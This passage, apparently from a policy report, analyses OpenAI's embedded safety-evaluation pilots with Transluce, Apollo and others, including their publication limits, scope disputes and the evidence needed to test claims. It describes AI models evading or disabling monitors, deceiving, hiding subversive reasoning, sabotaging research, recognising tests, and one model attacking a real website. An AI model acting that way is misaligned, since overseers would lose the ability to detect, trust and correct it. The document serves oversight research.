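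Transluce has editorial control of its report, with two important restrictions. OpenAI can request redactions of intellectual property and "other non-public information", a much broader category than the Forum's letter would allow. And Transluce can't publish any results about internal-only models.

Suppose Transluce found that OpenAI's deception tests miss 10% of cases on a released model and 50% on a newer internal one. The public report could include only the first figure. The committee would receive both because it gets the complete report, but public readers could think the tests are much more reliable than they are. The case for embedding is also strongest for internal models, since outsiders can test a released model without working inside OpenAI.

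#### Apollo's terms

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a longer pilot, with a team of six working within OpenAI for four months. Apollo plans two public reports, one on what the training process rewards and one on evaluations, internal use and whether anyone could detect subversion. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but may not request redactions simply because a finding is unfavourable.

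The terms that Mowshowitz quotes include an unusual rule about conversations with staff. Apollo can't publish information based on these conversations unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

If an engineer mentioned that a monitor had been off for a week, for example, Apollo would need either OpenAI's confirmation or the monitor's logs. The rule reasonably protects OpenAI from hearsay, but it is fair only if Apollo can see enough records to check what people tell it. Any limit on records therefore also limits what Apollo can publish from interviews.

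#### How this compares with earlier contracts

These terms are better for outsiders than OpenAI's older ones. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes excerpts from contracts that required assessors to get written approval before publishing. The contract terms were also confidential, so an evaluator could have trouble explaining why its report left something out. Apollo and Transluce can now explain their restrictions publicly, which may prove to be the most valuable change in the pilots.

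The ban on publishing results about internal-only models dates back to at least the 2025 excerpts, which treated findings from unreleased models as confidential. OpenAI has expanded evaluators' access to records more than their freedom to tell the public about its newest models.

Goodfire's role is less clearly an independent assessment. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, who will use them to improve safety, though Goodfire will also publish some. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work, and cites a report by *The Information* that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. Such work can make a model safer, but a developer shouldn't count it as an outside check unless the evaluator can publish unfavourable conclusions.

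### The dispute over scope

Critics objected almost immediately. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors' access had "very narrow scopes" and that only two of the groups seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. Von Arx also objected that no assessor could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before a substantive conversation. Employees can point out what an investigator has missed, but they may be less willing to speak up if their employer has to know about the conversation first.

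OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It said assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the list. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work with outside assessors, said the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. OpenAI also has good security reasons to be careful with outsiders, as it found when a fault in Irregular's test environment let an OpenAI model attack a real website.

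Mowshowitz welcomes the pilots and the choice of evaluators but concludes that the pilots don't meet Altman's pledge of 12 September. OpenAI presented them as fulfilling its commitments under the White House Accord, a set of voluntary promises from late September, and didn't mention the pledge. Transluce agrees that the pilots fall short, describing its own access as "not comparable" to an employee's. Its chief executive, Jacob Steinhardt, had signed the Forum's letter in a personal capacity, so Transluce presumably accepted the narrower terms as a first step.

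The argument became more serious in December, when Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, said that OpenAI had interpreted the full scope of Apollo's assessment as "one part of one model's training". Apollo considers this scope too narrow for a credible embedded assessment, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026).

Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* that Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, called Meinke's statement a "mischaracterization of the initial access we were intending on giving Apollo". Chen was also disappointed at what looked like an attempt to influence the decision during the talks. Nightingale sided with Apollo and judged the access insufficient to assess the claims in Apollo's remit. The talks were still going on as of 5 December.

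It is hard for an outsider to tell who is right, partly because OpenAI's announcement promised Apollo "selected" models and checkpoints and "relevant" training data without saying how many or who would select them. The announcement refers to models in the plural, which favours Apollo. But it also describes the list as access for the first of two stages, which gives some support to Chen's point about initial access. A schedule naming each model, the period of training and the types of record would have given both sides something to check.

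### Why access isn't yet evidence

*In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026), a piece about the pledges from the American think tank Brookings, asks how to ensure that the results of all this access are useful. An evaluator can have on-site access and a million transcripts and still be unable to say whether a model is safe. Access produces evidence when the evaluator uses it to test a claim that could turn out to be false.

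Apollo's pilot is well structured for this because it begins with four claims. The table suggests what Apollo would need to test each claim and what could count against it.

| Claim | What a test requires | A finding that would count against it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training didn't reward subversion | Reward data and transcripts from across training | The model earned higher scores when it evaded a monitor |
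| Strong tests don't elicit subversion | Several checkpoints and the computing power to test them | One checkpoint disables its oversight during a realistic task |
| Models never attempted subversion in internal use | Logs from wherever the company uses them | One confirmed attempt |
| Someone would detect subversive reasoning | Chains of thought and the monitors' verdicts on them | The monitors miss planted examples |

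If Meinke's description is accurate, Apollo could test part of the first claim, but only for one part of one model's training. Finding a problem there would be important, but a clean result would not show whether the rest of that model's training had problems. The third claim would remain untested because it depends on what happened when staff used the models.

Even METR's wider access has limits. Suppose METR read 3,000 randomly chosen transcripts from a training run and found no misbehaviour. By the rule of three, the true rate could still be as high as 0.1%, or 10,000 transcripts in a run of 10 million. METR is more likely to find rare misbehaviour with targeted searches for suspicious patterns, which it is free to revise as it learns. But if those searches find nothing, there is no equally simple way to calculate how much they could have missed. METR could estimate this by checking how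 many planted examples its searches find.

Transluce's question suits a short pilot better. Transluce is examining whether OpenAI's tests detect certain behaviours, so it can run its own tests on the same models and compare the results. If its tests repeatedly find deception that OpenAI's tests miss, that is good evidence of a weakness in OpenAI's tests, even after six weeks. But the comparison will depend on which tests OpenAI chose to show Transluce. A set chosen by Transluce, or at random from a full list, would support a conclusion about OpenAI's testing as a whole.

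The pilots last six weeks, or about 30 working days before subtracting holidays, which is a real improvement on the Code of Practice's 20 and the three that Apollo had with Astra. But none of them is the continuous assessment that GovAI wants. None has a stated focus on the permissions of agents inside the company either, which is one of GovAI's three starting areas and probably the one most relevant to agents breaking into another company's systems.

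### Progress at other companies

There is less public evidence of progress elsewhere. Anthropic had said it would set up an embedded programme, and in November METR published an assessment of how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's development of new models. NPR reports that the findings worried some researchers, who saw them as a sign that companies may be getting close to AI that builds more powerful AI by itself. How far AI speeds up development is a good question for outsiders with access to a company, because the answer depends on how staff use a model as well as what the model can do. But an assessment of one question doesn't establish that evaluators have employee-level access in general.

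Apollo Research assessed Gemini 4 Argon at Google DeepMind in October, a month after Hassabis's statement. Its summary describes a familiar kind of model test. Argon misbehaved significantly less often than earlier models, but Apollo was less confident in this result because Argon was also much more likely to say it suspected a test. It once greeted the evaluators in its chain of thought. Argon also scored close to the maximum on Apollo's tests of its ability to sabotage AI research, so those tests can no longer measure the limit of that ability.

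Anyone judging the other companies' pledges should look for details like those Transluce has published, such as which records it can read, who can refuse a request and what it can't report.

### The pilots as a staged regime

OpenAI describes November's agreements as a first phase. OpenAI and Transluce have agreed that they intend to carry out a more complete assessment in early 2027, with broader and deeper access. This resembles a gate between two tiers of access, but it isn't one yet because it has no stated criteria for moving from the first tier to the second.

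Transluce's published terms include no criteria for granting or ruling out the broader access, and Transluce and OpenAI haven't finalised the details. If OpenAI offers less in 2027 than Transluce expects, Transluce can complain but won't be able to show that it met the conditions. Apollo's dispute is an example of how this can go wrong. The two sides began arguing about the first stage within three weeks of announcing it.

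The checks that OpenAI has described concern the evaluators more than the models. OpenAI screens Transluce's staff, and its protocols for the programme also cover conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods. This is the right emphasis for embedded evaluators. A rule that opened the next step only after reassuring results would shut them out of the models that most need study. The criteria for 2027 should therefore depend on whether the evaluators kept OpenAI's information secure and whether their questions require deeper access. OpenAI could have set them before December, for example:

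- The evaluators caused no serious security breach, or have fixed the cause of any that occurred.
- If a declined request prevented them from testing an agreed claim, the next assessment includes that access or a safer way to get the same evidence.
- An alarming result may lead to tighter security, but it doesn't reduce what the evaluators can examine.
- Public criticism of OpenAI doesn't count against them, provided they haven't disclosed confidential information.

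The last criterion matters because of Chen's reaction to Meinke. Chen didn't threaten to reduce Apollo's access, and companies often prefer to negotiate in private. But evaluators waiting for a decision about their access may reasonably wonder whether complaining will hurt their chances, and a written rule would remove some of that doubt.

OpenAI makes most of the decisions. It chose the evaluators, approves Transluce's staff, rules on requests for more access and can ask for redactions. Appeals can go to the Safety and Security Committee, which is better than leaving everything to the staff whose work Transluce is examining, but the committee is still part of OpenAI. Transluce's published terms give no role to an independent panel or a regulator, two of the decision-makers considered earlier.

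Outsiders will be able to check more than they could after the Hugging Face investigation, though much less than the evaluators themselves. When Transluce publishes its report, readers can count the requests OpenAI declined and see which conclusions were weakened as a result. They can also compare the assessment's conditions with AEF-1, which Transluce has promised to use for its disclosures. In Apollo's reports, they can look for statements that OpenAI refused to confirm. They can't see how the internal-only models performed or judge evidence that OpenAI has redacted, and must rely for both on a committee that has no stated duty to publish what it learns.
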